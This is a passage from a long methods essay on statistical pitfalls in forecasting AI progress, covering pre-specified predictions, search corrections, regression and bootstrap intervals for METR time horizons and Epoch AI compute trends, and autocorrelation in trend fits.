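| Removing the date trend shrinks the factor's share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not met |
| The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | The planned rule finds such a factor | It finds only one factor in all | Not met |
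| Several factors predict an economic benchmark's scores better than one index does | The interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), and all four improve | Met, with one type of method |

Without a plan, it would have been easy to round 14.9 up or to justify a threshold of 14 afterward. Zhu reported the prediction as not met. But the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large as predicted. Missing the threshold by 0.1 points is therefore very little evidence against the prediction. A better rule would have used the interval, for example by requiring all of it to lie above some minimum.

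Zhu set the 15-point threshold with an earlier study in mind, but had misread that study as reporting a drop from 72% to 41%. After finding the error, Zhu rightly kept the threshold because the plan had fixed it, though 15 points is still not a meaningful number.

The verdict also depended on a departure from the plan. According to Zhu's list of deviations, the main analysis was supposed to use one row per model, but Zhu used one row per configuration because that seemed more conservative. With one row per model, the drop is 24.1 points and the prediction succeeds. The change went against Zhu's own prediction, so it doesn't look self-serving. Readers can tell that 24.1 is the result under the original plan only because Zhu published the list of deviations.

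The plan did not say which statistical method to use for the last prediction, and the choice changed the result. Using several factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 and 0.036 with two linear methods, but increased it by 0.23 and 0.18 with two methods based on decision trees. Zhu based the verdict on the linear method with the lowest error and reported all four results. An analyst who tried all four and published only one could have concluded either that using several factors reduced the error or that it increased it.

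Even the timing of a plan is hard to prove. File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard. But Zhu deposited the plan in a public registry only afterwards, and describes the file records as weaker evidence than a registry's timestamp. The leaderboard was already public, so no timestamp could show how much of it Zhu had seen before writing the plan.

### Correcting a forecast after the search

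Most forecasters have already tried alternatives without recording them. The same problem arises in finance when analysts test millions of trading strategies on past prices and report the best. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed a correction for the number of strategies tried.

A Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the best of many such strategies will look good by luck. If 36 independent results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best of them will be about 2.1 on average. The correction compares the reported ratio with this lucky maximum instead of with zero. For bell-shaped returns the formula is:

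DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 + SR²/2))

SR is the reported Sharpe ratio, SR₀ is the maximum expected from luck alone, and T is the number of observations. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, which converts its input to a number between 0 and 1. A DSR of 0.5 means that the reported ratio equals the maximum expected from luck, and a DSR near 1 means that luck is an unlikely explanation.

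Saks applied this formula to AI forecasts, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which extrapolated growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to argue for human-level AI by about 2027. Saks predicted beforehand that the correction would make the forecast's 95% interval at least 2.3 times as wide. He estimated that there were between 7 and 189 alternatives and used the geometric mean, about 36. With a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 and 12 observations, the DSR is 0.715. The correction made the interval 1.285 times as wide, extending it from 2025–2029 to 2025–early 2030.

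Saks reported that the prediction had failed. He had a larger figure, 1.54, which includes an allowance for regulatory delay, but he didn't use it to soften the result because his prediction was about the search correction alone.

However, the prediction could never have succeeded. In every case Saks reports, the search correction multiplies the interval's width by 1 + (1 − DSR). Since the DSR cannot be below zero, the interval can at most double in width. Saks blames his own overconfidence and says he set the threshold by intuition, without calculating the correction first. Trying made-up inputs in the formula would have shown within minutes that the threshold of 2.3 was impossible to reach. A plan should include that check, because a test with only one possible result provides no evidence.

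### Does the correction transfer to AI forecasts?

The figure of 1.285 depends heavily on inputs that nobody measured. The table shows the widening that Saks's formula gives when one of these inputs changes and the others stay fixed.

| Inputs | Interval becomes wider by a factor of |
|---|---|
| As Saks set them | 1.29 |
| 7 alternatives instead of 36 | 1.03 |
| 189 alternatives | 1.66 |
| Sharpe ratio of 2.0 instead of 2.5 | 1.61 |
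| Sharpe ratio of 3.0 | 1.12 |
| Standard deviation across alternatives of 0.3 instead of 1 | 1.00 |

The number of alternatives is unknown because forecasters rarely list them. Saks's method sets the minimum at the number of variants a forecaster has published. This works badly for METR, which published a check with 10,000 variations of its analysis. That number exceeded the method's upper estimate and triggered an anomaly flag. METR ran the variations to show how much the results differed, as a careful forecaster should, not to pick the best one.

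Saks used the Sharpe ratio of 2.5 in an invented example, because AI forecasts have no returns from which to calculate one. Saks also constructed the interval of 2025 to 2029 from the essay's range of growth rates.

The last row of the table matters most. The lucky maximum depends on how much results differ between alternatives, and Saks's figure of 2.15 implies a standard deviation of 1. If the alternatives differed only because of noise in 12 independent observations, the standard deviation would be about 0.3 and the lucky maximum about 0.65, so the correction would barely change the interval.

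The formula also assumes that the observations are independent, which AI progress violates because one advance often improves many later models. Saks tried to allow for this dependence with an estimate based on resampling blocks of data. In simulations, the estimate needed 20 observations when the correlation between neighbouring ones was 0.3, 50 when it was 0.5, and more than 60 when it was 0.7. The forecast has only 12, so Saks labels the results speculative.

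Better inputs would not solve the deeper problem that searching has different effects in finance and AI forecasting. In finance, it can make a worthless strategy look profitable. Training compute, however, has grown for years whatever start date the forecaster picks, and searching changes the estimated growth rate. This can make a forecast too early or too late, depending on what the forecaster finds believable. There is also no natural way to convert the probability that a result beats luck into extra years on a forecast interval, so Saks had to choose a rule, and a different rule would give a different width.

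The correction therefore doesn't give a usable number for AI forecasts. A forecaster can learn more by running all 36 analyses and showing the range of dates. If the dates fall within a year of one another, the search did little harm, but if they are ten years apart, the published date depends mostly on the forecaster's choices. This range isn't a confidence interval, because the 36 analyses are not a random sample of all reasonable analyses and may share an error.

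Saks's criticism of current practice doesn't depend on the formula. He examined seven approaches to forecasting AI, including METR's and Epoch AI's, and found that none had fixed its method or a criterion for failure in advance, and none had corrected for multiple comparisons.

### What a plan cannot fix

Analysts have usually seen the past data before they write a plan. An analyst who knows that the ECI has risen faster since September 2024 can "pre-specify" that month as the start date, but the plan then offers no protection. In the example above, the 2027 scores don't exist yet but the baseline data do, so an analyst could make an acceleration easier to find by choosing an unusually flat stretch of the past as the baseline. Full protection requires data that nobody has seen, which for a trend means waiting. A one-year wait is a serious drawback for a forecaster who expects major changes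 within two years.

A plan can also commit an analyst to the wrong curve. Suppose a plan tests for a slowdown by comparing slopes in a benchmark's percentage scores. As scores approach 100%, the test will find a slowdown even if capability is still rising steadily. Its false positive rate is 5% only if steady progress would make the scores rise in a straight line, and fixing the analysis in advance doesn't ensure that.

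A plan also does not control what other analysts do. Suppose twenty analysts each follow a perfect plan and test, at the 5% level, a series whose trend has not changed. If the series are independent, the probability that at least one analyst finds an acceleration is 64%. If only that analyst publishes, readers see a single pre-specified result that is false. Public registration helps because it lets readers know about the other nineteen tests.

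A rigid plan, however, can miss something real. In January 2026, outside analysts could not have planned a test for the change of pace in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because OpenAI had not yet published the series. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends, which requires people to look at data without knowing what they will find.

Forecasters should therefore explore freely but label the results as exploratory. Zhu did this with the four economic benchmarks. The planned rule found only one factor, but when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three, all four benchmarks grouped together. Zhu treats the grouping as a hypothesis to test on a separate set of scores, not as evidence for the failed prediction.

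A second test of this kind removes most false findings, even after a very loose search. An analyst who tries 36 independent analyses will find a false acceleration in 84% of unchanged series. If the analyst then fixes the analysis that found the acceleration and repeats it on new data, only 5% of the false findings will pass again, so about 4% of unchanged series pass both stages. This assumes that the errors in the new data are independent of those in the old.

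## Putting an interval around a fitted trend

Fixing the analysis in advance determines which line the analyst will fit, but chance variation in the data can still tilt that line and throw off forecasts based on it. Analysts usually fit the line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the data points and the line. Least squares also provides formulas for the uncertainty in the slope and the forecast.

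### The formulas

Suppose a series has n models, with release dates t in years and values y in doublings. Let t̄ be the average release date, and let S be the sum of (t − t̄)² over all models, which is larger when the dates are more spread out. A model's residual is its value minus the fitted line's value at its date. The residual standard deviation s is the square root of (sum of squared residuals)/(n − 2). The divisor is n − 2 because the line's two coefficients were chosen to make the residuals small.

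- Standard error of the slope: s/√S
- Confidence interval for the line at date t₀: ŷ ± k·s·√(1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S)
- Prediction interval for a new model at date t₀: ŷ ± k·s·√(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S)

Here ŷ is the height of the line at t₀, and k is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. For a 95% interval, k is 2.23 with 12 models and falls towards 1.96 as the number of models grows.

The 1/n under the square root reflects uncertainty about the height of the line at the centre of the data, and (t₀ − t̄)²/S reflects uncertainty about its slope. A small error in the slope tilts the line around that centre, so the resulting error in the prediction grows with distance from it. The extra 1 in the prediction interval accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line, which more past data cannot remove.

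### Twelve models, a quarter apart

Suppose 12 models were released three months apart, the fitted slope is 2 doublings a year, and s is 0.5 doublings. The dates run from 0 to 2.75 years, so t̄ is 1.375 and S is 8.94. The standard error of the slope is 0.5/√8.94, or 0.167. Multiplying by 2.23 gives a margin of 0.37, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.63 to 2.37 doublings a year. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the slope, so its interval runs from 5.1 to 7.4 months and is lopsided around the central value of 6.

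| Date of the forecast | Years from the average date | 95% interval for the line | 95% interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average date of the data | 0 | ±0.32 doublings (a factor of 1.2) | ±1.16 (2.2) |
| Last model | 1.4 | ±0.60 (1.5) | ±1.27 (2.4) |
| One year after the last model | 2.4 | ±0.94 (1.9) | ±1.46 (2.7) |
| Three years after | 4.4 | ±1.66 (3.2) | ±2.00 (4.0) |
| Five years after | 6.4 | ±2.40 (5.3) | ±2.64 (6.2) |

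Within the range of the data, nearly all the uncertainty about a new model comes from the scatter of individual models around the trend. By three years past the end of the data, most of it comes from uncertainty in the estimated slope. The prediction interval then extends 2 doublings each way, so the new model could plausibly fall anywhere from a quarter of the forecast value to four times that value.

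Many forecasts estimate when the trend line will reach some level, so the interval needed is around a date. In this example, the line should rise six more doublings in the three years after the last model, and the 95% interval for when it reaches that level runs from 2.3 to 4.0 years after that model. The interval extends further on the late side because reducing the slope delays the date by more than increasing it by the same amount brings the date forward. These dates are for the trend line, and one unusually good model could reach the level sooner.

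Doubling the number of models over the same dates would cut the margin on the slope from 0.37 to 0.26, while spreading the original 12 models over twice as long a period would cut it to 0.19. Old data are therefore valuable for estimating a slope, provided the trend was the same then.

### Resampling when the formulas don't fit

The least-squares formulas estimate uncertainty from the scatter of the points around the line, so they miss the errors that METR's time horizons share because they are measured on common tasks. Analysts allow for these errors with the bootstrap, which treats the data as a stand-in for the wider population. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They then repeat the whole analysis on the new dataset. After thousands of repeats, they take the middle 95% of the results as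 the interval.

The analyst's choice of what to resample determines which uncertainty the interval measures. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis showed that about 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous. If METR resampled only the runs, those sets would reproduce the same result every time, and the interval would be far too narrow to show how a model would do on different tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples tasks because all attempts at a task share its goal, tools and environment.

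Resampling only tasks has the opposite gap, because the interval leaves out variation between runs. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents tune machine-learning systems, ran its commercial models only once each and warns that its intervals have this gap. The missing variation can be large. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution* ran one unchanged system on the same tasks three days apart and found an average difference of zero, with a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points each way.

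METR resamples at three levels. Kwa and colleagues used this procedure in METR's original 2025 analysis.

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw runs.
4. Refit the logistic curves to get new time horizons, then refit the trend line.
5. Repeat 10,000 times.

Drawing whole families first keeps similar tasks together. If a model is good at one kind of puzzle, a resample can include that family twice or leave it out, which shows how much the result depends on that family. Drawing each task separately would mix the families more evenly and understate this dependence.

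Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in different models' time horizons are highly correlated, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks makes every model's horizon look longer. This makes the slope of the trend more certain than any single point. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.7, they would contribute 45% less to the standard error of the slope than independent errors would. The height of the line remains uncertain because an error common to all the models shifts the whole line, and adding more models doesn't reduce that shift.

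The same correlation means that overlapping intervals don't show that two results are equal. When METR compared its old and new testing software, o3's intervals of 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150 minutes largely overlapped, yet o3 did significantly better on the old software. METR could detect the difference by comparing the scores task by task, which removes the variation due to which tasks were chosen.

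### Where the bootstrap gives false comfort

A bootstrap can only resample the cases it has. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a set of space-mission planning problems, has five cases in each family. That gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible ordered resamples, so its analysis could include all of them. But if a system scores zero on all five cases, every resample also scores zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero. *AstroAgentBench* notes that this interval doesn't establish that the system would fail on a sixth case.

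The bootstrap also repeats any mistake in the analysis. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting code included a penalty that made the logistic curves too shallow. Every resample went through the same code, so the intervals did not reflect the error. METR (2026) reports in a note on its modelling assumptions that removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

In the note, METR also tried reasonable changes to parts of the analysis that the bootstrap holds fixed. Excluding the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the strongest models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. Most of the changes lowered the recent estimates, but the results generally stayed inside the existing intervals, which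 are very wide. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the bootstrap does cover that choice.

### METR's forecast for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of task families, tasks and runs, but not from the choice of models.

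The least-squares formula covers the scatter of the models around the line. Readers can apply it even if a publication gives only n and R², because the standard error of the slope, as a share of the slope, equals √((1 − R²)/(R²(n − 2))). METR's fit had 11 frontier models and an R² of at least 0.96, which gives a margin of up to 15%. Treating the two sources of error as independent would give a combined margin of about 25%. The true figure is probably lower, because both sources include some of the same measurement error.

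Kwa and colleagues then asked when a model would reach a 50% time horizon of one month, which they defined as 167 working hours. They ran 10,000 random perturbations for each of several sources of error.

| Source of error | What changes from one repeat to the next |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks are in the suite |
| Runs | Which attempts count |
| Models | Which models are in the trend |
| Method | The weights on tasks and the strength of the penalty in the curve fit |
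| Human times | Every task's length, multiplied by a random factor |

Combining all of these gave a central estimate of late 2029 and an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The choice of tasks and runs contributed most of the width. A 95% interval would be about 50% wider if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the exercise with only the models from 2024 and 2025. Half of the probability then fell in 2027 and early 2028, and METR estimated the shift at about two and a half years. Changing the start date therefore moved the forecast by more than the width of the 80% interval, which was about two years. METR had much less confidence in the shorter series because it had only six models, although later models did outpace the 2019–2025 trend.

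Even the combined interval assumes that the past growth rate continues. Kwa and colleagues noted that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and from whether results on test tasks carry over to real work, both of which their plot leaves out. Their forecast of when models will reach a one-month time horizon depends heavily on the growth rate. They calculated that the model o1, with a time horizon of 39 minutes, was eight doublings short of a month, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. The forecast date would slip by 0.6 years if o1's true time horizon were half as long, but by 4.8 years if each doubling took twice as long.

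They named three possible causes of such a change. Training models to act over many steps could keep speeding up growth or give a one-time gain, limits on computing power could slow it, and AI that automates AI research could accelerate it. A bootstrap of past results contains no information about any of these.

The starting year also matters in METR's later estimates. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, while the original suite's doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223, so the two intervals don't overlap. Updating the suite had little effect on the long-run figure, since combining the new estimates with the old ones for pre-2023 models again gives a doubling time of about 196 days.

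### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The estimate covers models that ranked among the top five by training compute.

The formula above nearly reproduces the published interval for an earlier version of this fit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) used 42 language models that were in the top five when they came out. It found growth of 4.8× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1× to 5.6× and an R² of 0.91. Putting 42 and 0.91 into the formula gives an interval of 4.2× to 5.5×.

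The tight interval for the growth rate does little to narrow the range for any one model. If those 42 models were spread evenly from January 2020 to mid-2025, their residual standard deviation was about 1.2 doublings. One year past the data, the 90% interval for the trend line would then be a factor of 1.7 each way. The interval for a single new top-five model would be a factor of more than 4 each way, so a model with a third of the expected training compute would fall within it.

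The same analysis also used a bootstrap to forecast when training runs would last a year. Epoch AI fitted a second line to the compute that each model would have received from a one-year training run on its own hardware. This line grew more slowly, at 3.2× a year, and the two lines should meet when actual runs last a year. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the models, refitted both lines and recorded the meeting date. The central estimate was March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. Allowing runs of up to three years moved the meeting date to 2031. The interval does not account for uncertainty about the maximum run length, because every resample assumed a one-year limit.

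The rules for including models matter just as much. In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted trends to many subsets of its database. The estimates are now out of date, but they come from a single dataset, so the differences between them are due to the choice of models and years. Epoch classed a model as "notable" if it was highly cited, widely used, historically important or state of the art on a recognised benchmark.

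| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5× to 11.8× |
| Top ten by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Top ten, after a slowdown | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
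| Top ten language models, after a slowdown | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |

The growth rate in the second row is almost the same as in the first, but the interval is wide because the data cover little more than two years. It runs from slow growth to more than a tenfold increase each year.

Training compute for language models as a group grew almost twice as fast as it did for the best ones after 2020. According to Epoch AI, this is because early language models were small compared with the largest AI systems of the time and spent several years catching up. A forecaster who extended the group's 9.5× trend would have assumed that language models could keep growing at that rate after they had caught up.

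Changing how many models count as the frontier has little effect on the fitted trend. When Epoch AI varied the cut-off from the top 5 models to the top 20, the annual growth rate since 2010 stayed between 5.15× and 5.44×. But its previous definition of the frontier, which compared each model with the average of its time, gave 3.7× on the same data. The interval for that estimate, 3.4× to 4.0×, does not overlap the 4.9× to 5.7× for the top ten. Over three years, the two central rates imply growth of about 50× and 150×. Each interval accounts for variation in the sample of models under one rule, but not for uncertainty about which rule is better.

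Outliers can also shift the result. The estimated slowdown to 4.2× excludes two versions of AlphaGo, a system for playing the board game Go that used most of its training compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3×, because two very large values near the start of the recent period flatten the fitted line. Epoch AI had a reason for excluding them, but there is also a case for including them, so the fair course is to publish both figures, as Epoch AI did.

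The most extreme result came from OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, whose compute grew 10.9× a year with an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. Over three years, the ends of that interval imply growth of 64× and about 245,000×. With five models, about one bootstrap resample in ten contains only one or two different models, and a line fitted to so few points is almost meaningless. Epoch AI called the trend "incredibly noisy" and preferred the figure of 5.3× for all of OpenAI's top models. Growth in flagship pretraining compute then slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* sets out the argument that a shortage of chips and cheaper ways of improving performance caused a pause.

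The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A single trend line fitted to both periods would not match the growth rate in either one.

### Four assumptions

All these intervals depend on the fitted curve having the right shape. Suppose that in the 12-model example the true slope rose steadily from 1.6 doublings a year at the start of the data to 2.4 at the end. A test for curvature would usually miss this, because the bend is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. But if the slope kept rising at that rate, the true trend three years after the last model would be 2.7 doublings above the fitted straight line, well outside the 95% prediction interval of ±2.0. Different curves can be this hard to tell apart in real data too. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*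 found four that fit METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts.

The curve that produces each point can also be wrong. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional failure on one flattens the whole curve. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

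The least-squares formulas also assume independent residuals. If a model above the line tends to be followed by others above it, 12 models carry less information than 12 independent ones, and the intervals will be too narrow.

The third assumption is constant scatter, and METR's series clearly violates it. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about 2 in each direction, and larger for the newest models. The formulas spread this extra noise evenly over the whole series, but it is concentrated at the end, where it affects the slope most.

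If the first nine of the 12 models have a scatter of 0.3 doublings and the last three have a scatter of 0.85, the overall figure is still about 0.5, so the analyst would compute almost the same interval. But if new models are as noisy as the last three, the standard error of a forecast three years out is 1.3 doublings instead of 0.9. A correct 95% interval would extend at least 2.6 doublings each way, a factor of 6 instead of the 4 given by the formula. The usual remedy is weighted least squares, which gives noisy points less influence. Kwa and colleagues found that it made little difference in 2025, when METR's suite still had enough hard tasks for the best models. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 suite.

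Finally, the models in the series have to be representative of those in the forecast. METR asks readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. An interval fitted to the measured models applies to the next model METR measures, which may not be the best one available.

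Training compute has a similar problem. Epoch AI can include a model only if it can estimate the compute, and some of its estimates rest on partial information about hardware, benchmark scores or leaks. A forecaster who uses compute to predict benchmark scores should leave out any value that Epoch AI inferred from such scores, because that estimate already assumes a relationship between the two. If developers stop disclosing enough about their largest runs, those models drop out of the series. The fitted growth rate then falls even if training compute keeps growing at the same rate, and the interval can stay just as narrow.

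## Allowing for errors that carry over from one model to the next

Least squares assumes that each model's residual is unrelated to that of the model before it, but AI models build on earlier ones. A developer reuses much of the code, training data, staff and hardware from its last model, and competitors copy what worked. If a better training method lifts one model above the trend, the next few will probably be above it too. Correlation between neighbouring errors is called autocorrelation.

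Forecasts of AI progress often ignore errors that carry over from one model to the next. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted a line to ten OpenAI models from METR's data and projected it to the end of 2030. Four of the ten were versions of GPT-4, but the fit treated them as independent data points. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) put ranges on its forecasts by resampling models 10,000 times, which also treats every model as independent.

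Including only record-setting models in a trend also makes their errors dependent, because a record can never fall. On Epoch AI's capability index, o1-mini set a record of 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 raised it to 142.7 in December. At the average pace of 14 points a year, the record would have risen 3.7 points between the two releases, but it rose about 6. If part of that rise was luck, the record stayed too high until another model beat it.

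### Two unrelated series that seem related

Autocorrelation can also make unrelated series appear related. In the classic demonstration, *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of independent 50-step random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random shock. They regressed one walk in each pair on the other and applied the usual 5% test for a relationship.

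The test found a significant trend about three-quarters of the time. The formula had understated the standard error of the slope by a factor of 5.6, so a t-statistic (the slope divided by its standard error) needed to exceed 11.2, instead of about 2, to be significant.

In a second experiment, they tried to explain one walk with up to five others, all unrelated to it. They then repeated the test on the changes from one step to the next.

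| Number of unrelated explanatory series | False positives, values | Average R², values | False positives, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

A random walk that drifts upwards tends to stay up for a long time, so 50 values may contain only two or three real swings. Two such series will often swing together, or in opposite directions, by chance. The changes from one value to the next are independent, so the test works roughly as it should on them.

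AI series make the problem worse because, unlike those walks, they tend to rise. If two unrelated series each rise by two doublings a year for 12 quarters, with independent scatter of 0.5 doublings around their lines, their correlation will be about 0.92. A plot of log time horizon against log training compute would therefore show a strong correlation even if compute had no effect on the time horizon.

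The slope of such a plot is no more informative, because it is just the ratio of two growth rates. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons rose by about 1.71 doublings a year, while Epoch AI's estimate for training compute is 2.32. Plotting one against the other would suggest that each doubling of compute adds 1.71/2.32, or 0.74, doublings of time horizon.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found the same arithmetic in 51 technologies. Engineers have long noted that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. But cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that its effect is hard to separate from that of time. Forecasts based on production were therefore only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone, even though they used the actual future production figures.

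To learn about the effect of compute, an analyst has to check whether models with unusually large training runs for their date also have unusually long time horizons. There is barely enough public data to do this. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no training compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems it audited, including all those released in 2026. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon from METR, so at most eight of the 62 systems could have both numbers. Experiments in which a developer varies the compute are much better evidence that compute matters.

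### Shocks that fade and shocks that stay

A single series extended over time has a related problem. There are two simple ways to add randomness to steady growth:

- Scatter around a fixed line: yₜ = a + b·t + eₜ
- Random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ

In both equations, b is the average growth per step and eₜ is a random shock. In the first, a shock affects only one model, so knowing that a model is one doubling above the line doesn't help predict how far the next will be from it. In the second, growth continues from wherever the last shock left the series, so an upward shock of one doubling raises every later value by the same amount.

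The forecasts differ too. With a random walk, the best forecast starts at the latest value instead of at the fitted line, and adds the average past step for each step ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

k²(h + h²/m)

where k is the standard deviation of the shock in one step, h is the number of steps ahead and m is the number of past steps used to estimate the drift. The first term, k²h, comes from future shocks, which pile up one after another. The second comes from the estimated drift. An average of m steps has a variance of k²/m, and an error in it grows in proportion to h, so its variance grows with h².

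In the earlier example, 12 models were released a quarter apart, with growth of two doublings a year. If each quarter brings a permanent shock with an estimated standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the uncertainty depends on the 11 steps between the models and the 12 steps in a three-year forecast. The forecast variance is 0.25 × (12 + 144/11), or 6.27, so the standard deviation is 2.50 doublings. The 95% multiplier from the t distribution is again 2.23, which gives a range of about 5.6 doublings either side of the forecast.

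| Forecast for a new model | Fixed line, scatter of 0.5 | Random walk, quarterly shocks of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | ±1.3 doublings (a factor of 2.5) | ±1.2 (2.2) |
| One year | ±1.5 (2.7) | ±2.6 (6.1) |
| Three years | ±2.0 (4.0) | ±5.6 (48) |
| Five years | ±2.6 (6.2) | ±8.4 (330) |

The central forecast is 64× growth over three years. Under the random walk, the 95% range runs from 1.3× to about 3,000×. Even if the true drift were known, future shocks would still make the range extend 3.4 doublings either side of the central forecast.

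An analyst usually wouldn't notice that the errors in such a series carry over. If they fitted a straight line to 12 points from this random walk, the typical residual would be about 0.48 doublings, almost the same as the 0.5 in the fixed-line example, and R² would be about 0.94 in both cases. But the usual formula would put the standard error of the slope at 0.16 doublings a year, while slopes fitted to such walks vary with a standard deviation of 0.64. A correct 95% interval for the doubling time would run from 3.6 to 18 months, instead of the 5.1 to 7.4 months given by the usual formula.

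### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether the costs of real technologies follow the random walk, using historical cost data, most of it yearly. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many were industrial chemicals, and the rest included transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and beer.

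They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Each forecast used six years of costs, and so five yearly changes, to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. Moving the starting date through every series produced 6,391 forecasts. To compare fast and slow technologies, they divided each error by the volatility estimated from the same six years.

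The errors grew with the forecast horizon as h + h²/m predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would give. A range from the simple formula would therefore have needed to be about 1.4 times as wide.

Farmer and Lafond explained the excess by letting part of each year's shock recur in the next year's change. A recurring share of 0.63 reproduced the size of the errors at nearly all horizons, and after rescaling, the errors closely followed the predicted t distribution. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the overall size of the errors, which weakens that match as evidence for the model, but this choice did not guarantee that one value would work across 20 horizons and dozens of technologies. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, and with that value the predicted distribution failed their tests.

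The choice of technologies probably also helped. They dropped 13, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They chose which to drop using the complete series, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Someone who had extrapolated every promising early trend would have been disappointed more often.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had earlier used fixed trend lines to make hindcasts for 62 technologies. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. One would expect this if shocks last, because a forecast that starts from the old trend line leaves out the most recent shocks.

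*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, a later paper, checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Ranges from statistical methods contained the actual cost much more often than experts' ranges did. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, probably because policy and markets had changed the whole energy sector. A random walk with constant drift allows for many separate shocks, but not for a change in the drift itself, let alone one that affects every series at once.

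Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) found in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* that overfitting and selective data still weakened energy forecasts, and they called for more systematic testing.

### What a dozen points can reveal

The oldest check for autocorrelation is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which divides the sum of squared changes between neighbouring residuals by the sum of squared residuals. It is close to 2 when residuals are independent and approaches 0 when each residual is close to the one before it. Granger and Newbold treated a low value as proof that the equation was wrong, however high its R².

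McCallum argues in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that this warning largely solves the problem. Regressions between random walks usually leave strongly autocorrelated residuals, which a careful researcher would notice and correct for. In McCallum's simulations, the corrected tests had false positive rates close to the intended rates.

That defence works only if the series is long enough for the warning to show. For the 12-point random walk above, the Durbin–Watson statistic is typically about 1.1. In the standard tables for 12 points and one explanatory variable, any value between 0.97 and 1.33 is inconclusive. A popular rule of thumb is to worry when the statistic is lower than R², but that would not flag a problem either, since 1.1 is above the R² of 0.94. The fitted line tilts to follow the walk, which removes much of the evidence of correlated errors from the residuals.

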